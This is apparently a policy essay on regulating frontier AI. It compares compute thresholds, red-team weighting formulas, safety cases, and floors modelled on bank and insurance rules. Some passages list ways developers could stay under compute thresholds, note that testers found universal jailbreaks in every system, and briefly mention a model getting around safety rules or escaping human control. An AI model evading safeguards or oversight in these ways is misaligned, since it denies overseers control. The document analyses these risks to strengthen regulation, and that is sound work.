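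Some risky models already fall below the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model trained with about $10^{24}$, a tenth of that amount. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that different kinds of AI model use vastly different amounts of computation, and that the amount does not reflect how widely people use a model. It advises against using computation alone.

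The threshold can also miss capability that developers add after the main training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving later training out of the count, because it usually took about 1 percent as much computation as the main run and at most about 14 percent in a large AI model. That advice is now outdated. In the larger Thomson model, continued training on text and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers, together took 85 percent of the computation its developer counted. The EU's approach looks better, since a recital of the Act includes in the count everything done to improve an AI model before its release.

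The EU still stops counting computation when a model is released. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every threshold regime it surveys attaches duties to computation in training and none to computation at the time of use. McFadyen and colleagues found that a user who gives an AI model ten times as many tokens can get noticeably better answers, but this extra computation doesn't count toward the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine this as one of four ways to build a highly capable AI model while staying under the threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an already trained model.

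Heim and Koessler argue that a developer using a given algorithm cannot cut computation without also losing capability, whereas it could lower its score on a particular benchmark and leave the AI model as able as before. This is a good answer to crude evasion, but a weaker one to the techniques Pistillo and Villalobos describe, which recover the capability by other means. Pistillo and Villalobos propose legal repairs and still defend the compute threshold because it easily, if imperfectly, identifies potentially dangerous AI models in advance.

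The strongest reply is to use the number only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. It would identify which AI models need a closer look, and capability tests would then determine the safeguards. Regulators in other fields already use numbers this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts a detailed assessment of a contaminated site only after the concentration of a pollutant passes a set level, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The AI Act also provides for models that the filter misses, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The argument about ESM3 relies on that power.

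A filter of this kind leaves someone to judge how large the margin should be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) opposes this and argues that capability tests are unsuitable as the primary threshold because they cannot account for every risk an advanced AI system might pose. It concedes that new techniques would soon make any fixed figure obsolete.

### Mehta's buffer formulas

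Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes formulas, modelled on bank capital rules, that would determine how much protection an AI model needs. They apply to models that developers use inside their own companies. The protection, which he calls a buffer, consists of extra testing, outside audits and limits on what the model may do.

One formula estimates how much damage an AI model could cause if it misbehaved:

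$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk", C is the computation used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

In Mehta's hypothetical example, C is $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, A is 0.70 and R is 0.15, which gives $3.15 \times 10^{25}$. The developer has disclosed only part of what the AI model can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper values, which about doubles the result to $6.4 \times 10^{25}$. The strictest tier begins at $5 \times 10^{25}$, so the incomplete disclosure puts the AI model in that tier. The formula is conservative when information is missing, which gives a secretive developer a reason to disclose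 more.

Only C is measured, so someone has to decide that an AI model with broad access to tools but no power to release code should get an A of 0.70. Mehta wants standard tables so that any trained assessor would reach the same figure. A is also scaled against the most autonomous system available. If a rival releases a system 1.4 times as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's A falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and its estimated danger falls too, although the model hasn't changed. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate because the rules are meant to follow the whole industry, but it would be a poor way to measure how close a model is to a fixed level of harm.

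The second formula measures how thoroughly people have tried to break the AI model, a practice known as red-teaming:

$$\text{CRTH} = \sum_i h_i \times \iota_i \times \alpha_i$$

CRTH stands for "cumulative red-team hours". For each group of testers, h is the hours spent testing, ι is a weight for independence from the developer, and α is a weight for access. α is 1.0 for testers with full access to the AI model's internals and 0.2 for testers who can only send it messages. In a hypothetical example, the developer's own staff test for 500 hours with full access, and an outside group tests for 200 hours by sending messages.

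| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 500 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 250 |
| Outside group | 200 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Total | 700 | | | 290 |

The 700 hours count as 290. If the developer gave the outside group full access, its 200 hours would count in full and the total would rise to 450 without any more testing. The formula therefore rewards developers for giving outside testers more access, and does so more directly than a duty to test "appropriately" would.

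The total also depends heavily on weights that nobody has calibrated. Mehta calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders", and his example gives a developer's staff an independence weight of 0.3, which would cut the 290 to 190. In that example, 1,680 hours of testing count as 588, short of the required 1,000, so the developer must add independent tests and limit the AI model's use in the meantime. With an independence weight of 0.7, the same hours would count as 1,068, enough to pass.

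A third measure scores how consistently an AI model behaves safely under pressure, and a poor result on any of the three raises the requirement. A developer therefore cannot offset thin testing with a low estimate of danger, much as a bank under Buckmann and colleagues' combined approach has to satisfy every ratio. Mehta himself raises the most serious criticism. Unlike bank capital, capability is not an entry in accounts that an auditor can check, so ratios and tiers could make AI regulation look rigorous and provide false assurance. He answers that the figures are measuring tools to test in pilots before anyone relies on them.

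### Setting a number that nobody knows

The main objection to all these formulas is that nobody knows what numbers to put in them. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer for that reason. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify limits. Those four would prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a factor of a thousand.

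Supporters of formulas reply that a margin can be useful without being exactly right. A regulator can set it high, accept that it will stop some harmless AI models, and lower it as evidence arrives. Twenty experts made a similar argument about banks in a 2010 letter to the Financial Times, which the Heritage Foundation quotes. They asked for capital of at least 15 percent of total assets, five times the leverage requirement in Basel III, the agreement that followed the financial crisis. They thought the benefits of a much higher requirement would be substantial and the costs "minimal, if any", though they did not claim to know the ideal figure.

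The benefits carry over to AI more clearly than the drawbacks do. A regulator can later allow the release of an AI model it held back by mistake, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on computation alone for this kind of reason, provided developers may drop any that prove unnecessary. But a bank that must hold more capital can still lend, whereas a developer that fails a margin test may have nothing to sell, and the public then loses whatever good the AI model would have done. A high required margin also gives firms more to gain by getting around it, as life insurers' use of captives showed.

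The reply also depends on regulators revising the number. New York took 15 years to cut the excess out of its term insurance formula. Mehta's proposal includes an index of how fast AI capabilities are advancing across the industry. A regulator would have to explain publicly how it was responding to each movement in the index, but would still make the final decision. The EU has a simpler mechanism, as the AI Act lets the Commission change the computation threshold without a new law. The threshold is still the $10^{25}$ that legislators wrote into the Act in 2024. If the largest training runs have kept growing at the same pace, they are now more than 16 times as big as they were then.

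## The case for principles and judgment

Anthropic chose a sixfold buffer without being able to tell how large it needed to be, and a regulator setting one margin for every developer would know less. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers start with a broad aim, such as reducing the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and write detailed rules as evidence for them arrives.

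The proposal depends on two conditions, without which it would amount to self-regulation. Regulators and independent experts must closely oversee how developers interpret the principles, and governments must urgently build the expertise to do this. The proposed oversight is intrusive. Regulators could demand information, order a developer to change its practices and perhaps station their own staff permanently in its offices. Outside experts would test the AI models and audit whether the developer had followed its own policies. Only developers of frontier AI would face all of these measures.

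The dispute with supporters of formulas is partly about timing. Schuett and colleagues expect the regime to become more rule-based as good practice emerges and regulators learn, but they oppose fixing the details early, even in voluntary technical standards.

US nuclear regulation, by contrast, began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements seemed too burdensome yet had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point to an important difference from AI, where most of the knowledge is inside the companies. The US military developed nuclear technology, so the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did.

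### Which requirements are ready to become rules

Schuett and colleagues assess each requirement separately. They decide how specific it can be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behavior would reduce it, how much firms need legal certainty, and how far firms' interests differ from the public's. They decide who should write the detail by asking who has the expertise and how often the text will need updating. They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023, and they say they are substantially uncertain about the exact results.

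Reporting duties were judged suited to fairly specific rules, because regulators already know roughly what information they need and developers have commercial reasons to withhold it.

Security came out in the middle, between the areas better suited to prescriptive rules and those better suited to principles. The main concern is theft of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model without its safeguards. Good protection depends on the details of each company's systems, and nobody is sure which AI-specific attacks are feasible. But national security agencies have long experience defending against hostile states, and experts have used that experience to draft fairly prescriptive guidelines.

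Rules on testing for dangerous capabilities should rely mostly on principles. Schuett and colleagues call the field more art than science and stress how hard it is to elicit a model's capabilities. The best techniques differ between AI models, and a model's developers know best which ones work on it. The law might therefore require only "adequate methods" of testing, or go slightly further and require developers to involve outsiders and use the results when deciding whether to release a model.

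Schuett and colleagues don't discuss the size of safety margins. But a margin is largely an allowance for what the tests miss, so by their reasoning it belongs near the principles end. Their result for reporting suggests that a regulator could leave the size of the margin open but prescribe exactly what a developer must disclose about it, including the test score, the token budget, each allowance and how the allowances are combined. The developer in the earlier invented example could still cut its total from 65 to 59, but the regulator would see which allowances had shrunk.

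Their view of testing also needs some updating, because their chapter, though revised in August 2025, relies on evidence from 2024. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them government researchers, have since measured how much a larger token budget raises scores. A regulator could now prescribe a minimum token budget for each test without prescribing the safety margin.

### How a safety case would justify a margin

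A developer that must keep an "appropriate" margin needs a way to show that its margin is appropriate. One candidate is a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. A reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, which emerged after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough.

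A safety case has four parts: the objective, the argument, the evidence and the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model is incapable of causing such harm because its abilities fall short of a series of limits. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much users and developers could improve the model after release.

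The sketch sets its margin in the scope, as a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that gives an AI model tools and lets it work in steps). It also covers gains from further training that uses over 10 percent as much computation as the original run. If the model's abilities grow beyond the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. The margin therefore comes with a reason for its size and a condition for reviewing it.

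The invented developer's second AI model scored 48 against a danger line of 60. It passed at 59 after the developer cut its allowances to 3 points for weak elicitation, 3 for later gains and 5 for other errors. In a safety case, the developer would have to justify the 3 points for later gains. Suppose its last three AI models gained 4, 5 and 7 points in the year after release. An allowance of 7 would bring the total to 63, and even the average of 5.3 would bring it to 61.3, so the model would fail either way.

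The developer could then propose a shorter period. Without any allowance for later gains, the total is 56, which leaves 4 points for them. If gains arrive evenly at 7 points a year, they would use up those 4 points in almost seven months. A safety case that expired after six months would need an allowance of 3.5 points, and the model would pass narrowly at 59.5. A reviewer might accept this if the developer ran the model on its own computers and could withdraw it. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the six-month limit would be useless, because nobody could recall the copies. A formula could treat these two cases differently only if its drafters had anticipated them.

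The sketched safety case is weakest where it connects the capability limits to the objective. No test can confirm a risk as low as one in ten million a year, so the case would rely on experts' judgment that an AI model below the limits meets the objective. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a safety case would be sound, even for near-future AI models.

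Critics of safety cases in other industries argue that they create false assurance, because a sound one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The researchers also expect regulators to need much more capacity before they can review safety cases for AI.

### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendation and add that someone who disputes any of them might reasonably prefer a regime with more rules. The table gives a judgment on how well each assumption holds in late 2026 and which way the conclusion shifts if it is false.

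| Assumption | Late 2026 | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Holds | More rules |
| Many safety practices are new | Holds for tests and margins, less so for reporting and security | More rules |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Weaker than in 2024 | More rules |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds | Looser principles |
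| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds for expertise, less so for information in the EU | Either way |
| Regulators can assess a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful | More rules, and crude ones |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds | More rules |

The assumption that developers have a conflict of interest is the only one whose failure would not favour formulas. If the conflict disappeared, Schuett and colleagues' framework would permit looser requirements. They concede that the conflict could support either regime, since a developer that cannot be trusted with a principle may also exploit loopholes in a rule. They cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example of gaming rules.

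Research by outsiders has weakened the claim that developers are best placed to innovate. Government researchers measured the effect of token budgets, and FAR.AI compared four developers' safeguards under identical conditions. But much of the work still requires access that only a developer can grant. METR's review of Anthropic, for example, relied on a private report the company had shown it.

Access to information has improved in the EU, where the AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate AI models itself. A regulator with information and expertise could write better rules and also judge safety cases better, so this progress doesn't settle the choice between prescribed formulas and principles-based judgment.

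The argument depends most on the claim that regulators can assess practices better than they can prescribe them. This is in tension with the claim that regulators lack expertise, because someone who doesn't know how to elicit an AI model's abilities may not notice that a developer did it badly. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging a practice is significantly easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help.

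METR's review supports relying on principles and judgment. No rule fixed the allowance for error around Anthropic's threshold of 2 for the pace of AI research, yet reviewers could see that an estimate of 1.97 was too close to rule out a crossing. The evidence from life insurance is less encouraging. Seven years after the principles-based method began, state regulators still could not fully follow parts of many insurers' reports, although those reports dealt with deaths and interest rates, which actuaries have studied for generations.

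If this assumption fails while the risks remain poorly understood, a regulator can neither judge a margin nor calculate a good one. Its best option may then be a crude formula that sets a high margin, since officials can at least check compliance with it.

The proposal has support elsewhere, but less of it is independent than the number of papers suggests. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends a flexible, principles-based UK regulator for the most advanced AI. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-wrote that paper, Schuett and colleagues' chapter, and Buhl and colleagues' paper on safety cases.

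### Principles in practice

Britain has been testing these ideas in financial regulation since before AI regulation existed. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's main financial regulator, had 11 broad principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, alongside several thousand pages of rules and guidance. In 2007 it announced that it would rely more on the principles.

The legal scholar Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, distinguishes principles on paper from principles in practice. Officials can tick boxes even when the rulebook contains principles, or work by principles even when the rulebook is detailed. Working by principles involves continuing discussion between regulator and firm about what a principle means, a focus on results, and penalties that depend on how the firm behaves. The EU Code's margin clause is a principle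 on paper, and the AI Office's staff will determine how far they work this way in practice.

Black uses a trade by Citigroup to show what principles can achieve. Five traders in London used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They broke no rule, because nobody had foreseen such a trade. The FSA fined the bank £4 million and took its £9.96 million profit for breaching the principles on due care and risk management. A developer might similarly keep a prescribed 25-point margin and then release an add-on that raised its AI model's score by 30 points. If the rules consisted only of a formula that measured the original model, a regulator would have no grounds to act.

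Principles also make the regulator depend on the firm's internal systems. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in a 2003 article that Black cites, call this management-based regulation. Officials examine whether the firm's own procedures will produce the result the regulator wants, instead of checking every action against a rule. For AI safety margins, they would ask who sets the allowance for weak elicitation, what evidence that person needs, and whether anyone without a stake in the launch date can overrule the decision.

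Black's main reservation is that a firm builds its systems to serve its own ends, above all profit. If those ends matched the public's, nobody would need to regulate the firm. The systems may also be weak. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 30 percent of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of the compliance role was a significant obstacle. AI developers' systems are probably weaker still, since their median governance score in Stelling and colleagues' comparison was 20 percent.

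Principles that depend on internal systems can strengthen a good compliance department and overload a weak one. Black calls this a paradox and describes six more, several of which bear directly on safety margins.

A principle can become an unwritten rule. The London Stock Exchange did not specify how many of its shares a company on its junior market had to offer the public, but it expected at least 10 percent. If AI Office staff came to regard 15 points as the smallest "appropriate" margin, Europe would have a formula that only insiders knew. Publishing guidance would help, but the FSA published so much of it that compliance officers studied every official's speech for hints.

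Uncertainty about what the regulator will accept can also make firms more cautious and more alike. Black counts this as a loss, since firms give up the flexibility that principles offer. For safety margins, the caution is welcome, because a developer unsure of the limit may stay further from it than a rule would require. The similarity is more worrying. Consultants sold British firms much the same compliance systems, and if AI developers all bought the same method of forecasting later gains, they would share its errors.

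Enforcement has to be firm enough to make principles credible. But if a regulator punishes every mistake, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules replace the principles. Inspectors also find rules easier to enforce against a reluctant firm. They can end an argument by pointing to the required size of a fire door, whereas a firm can dispute the meaning of "a safe system of work" indefinitely. An official who thinks a 3-point allowance is too small would face the same kind of open-ended dispute.

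Principles can also undermine the responsible behavior they are meant to encourage. Firms have to guess what the regulator will accept, and may end up calculating whether anyone will notice a breach and how large the fine would be. Principles work only where regulator and firm already trust each other, although their supporters expect them to create that trust. Black adds that detailed rules don't necessarily avoid these problems.

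### Northern Rock

In September 2007, five months after the FSA published its plans for principles-based regulation, depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions. It was the country's first bank run in well over a century, and the government nationalised the bank the following year. Parliament's Treasury Committee found a "substantial failure of regulation" (quoted in Black) and concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to stop the bank from endangering the financial system.

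*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2010) recounts what the FSA's internal auditors found when they reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock. The FSA was supposed to monitor Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis, although it had ranked the bank as relatively low impact. Its contact was remote and occasional. The rest of the organisation assumed that the monitoring was taking place, so nobody made up for its absence.

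Opponents of principles-based regulation blame the episode on more than a neglected file. The FSA's incoming chairman, Adair Turner, told Parliament that regulators had been too confident that markets would correct themselves. They checked that a bank had procedures and reporting lines and left its managers to judge whether the business was sound. Politicians of both main parties pressed the FSA to regulate even more lightly. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, later said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

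An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake by confirming that a developer has a safety framework, a risk officer and a document describing its margin, without asking whether the margin is wide enough.

Defenders of principles reply that the fault lay in the supervision. The auditors' findings support them, because a supervisor who rarely looks at a bank will also miss breaches of detailed rules. The FSA's record elsewhere also supports them, because in the same years it was intensively enforcing the duty to treat customers fairly. Firms had to show that they met this duty at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints, and had to send mystery shoppers to check their own sales staff.

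The FSA also rejected the customer satisfaction surveys that some firms offered as evidence that their products were suitable. It said that customers could not judge such opaque products and might be satisfied with an unsuitable one. An AI regulator would similarly need to recognise that a low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use does not prove that a developer's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

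Black suggests that the FSA was arguably not principles-based enough, since it never extended this approach to the soundness of banks. After the crisis, the FSA kept its 11 principles and the character of its rulebook changed little, but its supervision changed a great deal. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 percent, began to challenge bankers' judgments directly, and interviewed candidates for senior posts. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 applicants.

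The reply explains persuasively why the FSA missed the danger, but it doesn't show that the choice of regime made no difference. A simple limit on short-term borrowing would have needed far less attention to enforce, because an official could have checked it from the bank's accounts without visiting or trusting anyone. Formulas hold up better than judgment when supervisors are busy or complacent. But Black observes that every regulatory technique, including detailed rules, failed somewhere during the crisis.

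Her explanation for the FSA's uneven record is more troubling for AI. Ordinary customers are voters, and countries don't compete much for their business. But London and New York were competing fiercely for large banks, which could move if supervision became uncomfortable. Frontier AI developers resemble the banks because there are few of them, they operate across borders, and governments want their investment.

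Black concluded in 2010 that the loss of trust between the FSA and the banks might prove fatal to principles-based regulation in practice. Schuett and colleagues' proposal depends less on trust, since it assumes from the start that developers' interests conflict with the public's. It resembles the sceptical supervision that the FSA adopted after the crisis more than the approach that failed. But the FSA adopted it when banks had lost much of their political support, and an AI regulator would have to begin while governments were still competing to attract AI developers.

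## The case for company models inside prescribed limits

A formula can still work when supervisors are as inattentive as Northern Rock's were, but it leaves out whatever a firm has learned about its own risks. Letting firms use their own risk models above a prescribed minimum is meant to keep the strengths of both approaches. US life insurers already work this way, with the net premium reserve as a floor under their modelled reserves.

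A firm usually knows its product better than its regulator does, but it also profits from a low estimate of risk. A well-chosen limit barely restricts an accurate and honest firm, and it caps the damage that a mistaken or dishonest firm can do.

### Five industries that use both

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, found that all five industries in their survey use both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. A deterministic analysis assumes that a particular bad event happens, however unlikely, and checks whether the system survives it. A probabilistic analysis lists as many accidents as possible and estimates how likely and how severe each one is.

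| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive prescribed accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | The aircraft must climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Finance | Banks must undergo stress tests that assume a severe recession or market fall | Estimates of the loss at a stated probability |
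| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, which largely ignore the chance of an attack | Simulations of yearly losses in dollars |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Aviation is the most instructive case because its regulators changed their approach. In the late 1990s, they began moving from checking fixed design rules towards requiring manufacturers to find and manage their own hazards. Compliance with the rules had not prevented accidents in which people, procedures and equipment interacted badly. But regulators kept the engine-failure rule. The Navy relies far more on fixed requirements, and it bars probability estimates from submarine certification because nobody can verify them.

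Cybersecurity fits the pattern poorly, since a severity score ranks flaws without guaranteeing anything. The survey also describes what industries do without testing whether the mixture makes them safer. It is reasonable evidence that people who manage dangerous technology rarely trust one method alone, but weaker evidence for any particular mixture.

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to include both company models and prescribed limits, and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They concede that nobody can currently prove that an AI model meets this standard. A general-purpose AI model can fail in too many ways for anyone to list, it may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as a loss of human control. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

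A floor restricts a calculation and guarantees nothing about the AI model itself, so a regulator could adopt one without waiting for research on proofs of safety.

### The output floor in banking

Haldane and Madouros objected that banks could cut their capital requirements with their own risk models. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published a limit on this practice, now part of the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*. A bank adds up its risk-weighted assets (RWA) in two ways. It uses its own approved risk models for one total and the committee's standard formulas for the other. Its requirement depends on

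$$\text{RWA} = \max(\text{modelled total},\ 0.725 \times \text{standard total})$$

The second term is the output floor. In the committee's example, a bank's risk models give a total of 76 and the standard formulas give 140. The floor is 72.5 percent of 140, or 101.5, so the bank must use 101.5. Its minimum capital, 8 percent of the total, rises from 6.1 to 8.1. The bank still benefits from modelling, because the standard formulas alone would require 11.2.

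The floor applies to the total, so it can leave an extremely low estimate for one type of asset uncorrected. The example bank's risk model gives one class of loans a figure of 5, less than a sixth of the 32 that the standard formula gives. If the bank had used the standard figures for everything else, its total would have been 113, and the floor of 101.5 would have had no effect.

Two other rules show that supervisors can refuse to let banks use their own risk models. The committee requires a formula for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems. A country can also ban banks' own models altogether and still comply with the international standard.

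The committee says it aims to reduce "excessive variability" in the totals and make banks easier to compare. It gave banks several years to adjust, on a timetable published by the BIS, which hosts the committee. The table applies that timetable to the example bank.

| From January | Floor as a share of the standard total | Floor for the example bank | Total the bank must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 70 | 76 (its own figure) |
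| 2024 | 55% | 77 | 77 |
| 2025 | 60% | 84 | 84 |
| 2026 | 65% | 91 | 91 |
| 2027 | 70% | 98 | 98 |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 |

During the transition, a national supervisor may also limit the increase to 25 percent of the bank's own figure, which would hold the example bank at 95. The EU adopted the 72.5 percent floor in 2024, according to ISLA's *Basel III*. The PRA, Britain's bank supervisor, proposed the same percentage.

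### Solvency II and the choice of method

The EU limits insurers' risk models by requiring approval instead of setting a floor. Under Solvency II, which has applied since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate that amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own model for some or all of its risks.

The standard formula produces a charge for each type of risk and combines the charges with prescribed correlations, since different disasters seldom strike together. Suppose an insurer's charge is 100 for market risk and 60 for life insurance risk. The prescribed correlation between them is 0.25, so the combined charge is

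$$\sqrt{100^2 + 60^2 + 2 \times 0.25 \times 100 \times 60} \approx 129$$

instead of 160. An insurer using the standard formula therefore can't choose how to combine its charges, as the AI developer in the invented example could with its allowances.

An approved risk model can set an insurer's capital requirement well below the standard formula's figure, because Solvency II has no equivalent of the output floor. The insurer must instead show that its model is statistically sound, validate it against experience, document it, and prove that managers use it to run the business. After approval, the insurer can't return to the standard formula without its supervisor's permission, which stops it from picking the lower of the two figures each year. Supervisors can also order an insurer to build a risk model if its risks differ greatly from those the formula assumes.

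Requiring managers to use the risk model would be valuable in AI. If a developer's sales team promised customers a 10-point improvement within a year, its safety team would struggle to defend an allowance of 3 points for later gains. The regulator's power to order a risk model would help with unusual products, such as a specialised biology model that a formula designed for chatbots fits badly.

But approval depends on the judgment of the supervisors who grant it. If a supervisor accepts a poor risk model under Solvency II, no prescribed minimum limits the error, whereas bank regulation has the output floor. Solvency II also depends on an agreed level of protection, since its standard formula and company models both aim to cover all but the worst year in 200. Frontier AI has no such agreed target, but a regulator could set a floor in test points before one is agreed.

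### Credit that grows with evidence

The output floor gives a bank with decades of good data the same minimum as a bank with much weaker evidence. The error factor that limits annuity insurers' credit for hedging, from a chapter of the Valuation Manual called VM-21, adjusts the limit to the evidence. If A is again the reserve with future hedging and B the higher reserve essentially without it, the insurer must hold

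$$A + E \times (B - A) = B - (1 - E) \times (B - A)$$

The right-hand side starts with the cautious figure, B, and subtracts a credit for the insurer's hedging. E determines how much of that credit the insurer loses. If A is 100 and B is 180, the full credit is 80.

| Error factor E | Reserve | Credit for future hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 104 | 76 |
| 30% | 124 | 56 |
| 100% | 180 | 0 |

According to the NAIC, an insurer must support a low E with a back-test. It can run its model on the path that markets actually took and compare the predicted gains and losses on its hedges with the real ones. A prediction between about 80 and 125 percent of the real result supports a low E, so if the hedges gained $50 million, the prediction could be anywhere from about $40 million to $62.5 million.

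Even if an insurer's results are good, E must be 100 percent if the description of its hedging strategy is materially incomplete. Smaller gaps in the records also raise E, on top of any increase for a short history or a weak back-test, up to the same ceiling. Like Solvency II, the manual restricts switching between methods. An insurer may stop counting its current hedges in B at any time, but needs its regulator's approval to start counting them again.

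NAIC's *VM-22 PBR*, a 2025 draft of the chapter on fixed annuities, has a hedging section with the same main headings. The insurer still chooses its own E within the rules, and the back-test may cover only one calm year. Hedges that followed the market closely that year could fail in a crash.

### A floor under an AI safety margin

The Basel Committee and the NAIC wrote these rules for banks and insurers, so applying them to AI safety margins is an inference. The numbers that follow are invented.

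In the earlier example, the prescribed formula required a margin of 25 points. A regulator could let each developer calculate its own margin but set a floor at 80 percent of the prescribed margin, or 20 points. The developer would then use the larger of its own figure and 20 points.

The first AI model scored 40, and the developer's own allowances came to 17. The floor raises the margin to 20 and the total to 60, which is exactly the limit, so the AI model passes if the rule counts a tie as a pass. The second AI model scored 48, and the developer had trimmed its allowances to 11. With the floor, its total is 68 and it fails. The developer can't change that result by entering different assumptions, because the margin can't go below 20.

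| Floor, as a share of 25 points | Smallest margin | First AI model (score 40, own margin 17) | Second AI model (score 48, own margin 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57, passes | 59, passes |
| 50% | 12.5 | 57, passes | 60.5, fails |
| 72.5% | 18.1 | 58.1, passes | 66.1, fails |
| 80% | 20 | 60, passes | 68, fails |
| 100% | 25 | 65, fails | 73, fails |

Any floor above 48 percent and up to 80 percent lets the first AI model through and stops the second, so the regulator has some room for error. A formula on its own has to be about right for every AI model, but a floor only has to be high enough to stop the most optimistic assumptions.

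The developer's risk model still matters when it produces a higher margin than the formula. Suppose a third AI model scores 33, but the developer's risk model sets a margin of 30 because the AI model improves quickly with extra tools. The AI model's total is 63 and it fails, whereas the formula's margin of 25 would have given it a total of 58 and a pass.

The floor can still give the wrong result in close cases. If the first AI model really needed 12 points for weak elicitation instead of 6, its margin should be 23 and it should fail. With the floor it still passes, because the floor cuts the developer's error only from 6 points to 3. The floor would also stop the second AI model even if the developer had justified its smaller allowances with far more thorough tests.

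The Basel Committee bars banks from using their own risk models to calculate the standard total on which the floor is based, because a bank could otherwise lower the floor by changing its assumptions. An AI floor needs the same protection. Under the EU Code, the developer chooses both the risk tier and the margin, so it could meet a 20-point minimum margin by raising the tier from 60 to 70. The regulator would have to fix the tier and the test conditions, including a minimum token budget. It would also need some check on the test, because a weak test lowers the score to which the margin applies.

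A bank can also meet a single floor on its overall figure even if one of its estimates is very low. A developer should not be able to offset a thin margin on biological weapons with a wide one on cyberattacks, so each danger needs its own floor, in line with the separate judgments that the EU Code requires.

### Credit for safeguards

The margin in the example doesn't account for safeguards, but a developer whose AI model is above the danger line may argue that safeguards make it safe to release. The error factor suggests a way to decide how much of that argument to accept.

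Suppose a developer estimates that misuse of its AI model would cause $180 million of harm a year without safeguards and $10 million if the safeguards work as designed. The regulator will accept up to $50 million a year. It could credit more or less of the claimed $170 million reduction, depending on how well the safeguards have been tested.

| Evidence for the safeguards | E | Harm counted | Result |
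|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts attacked the current version at length, with full access, and it held | 5% | $18.5 million | Passes |
| A new safeguard did well in thorough trials but has no record in use | 30% | $61 million | Fails |
| The developer changed its safeguards and has not retested them, or its records are incomplete | 100% | $180 million | Fails |

A developer would need an E of about 23 percent or less to pass. Paying for better testing would be the quickest way to reach that figure, and it would also reveal faults the developer could fix. Mehta's weighted red-team hours could be one input to E, although nobody has calibrated those weights.

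On current evidence, few developers would earn 5 percent, since AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. Safeguards that withstood FAR.AI's attacks would still get a lower E than those that broke easily, even if the companies described them all with equal confidence.

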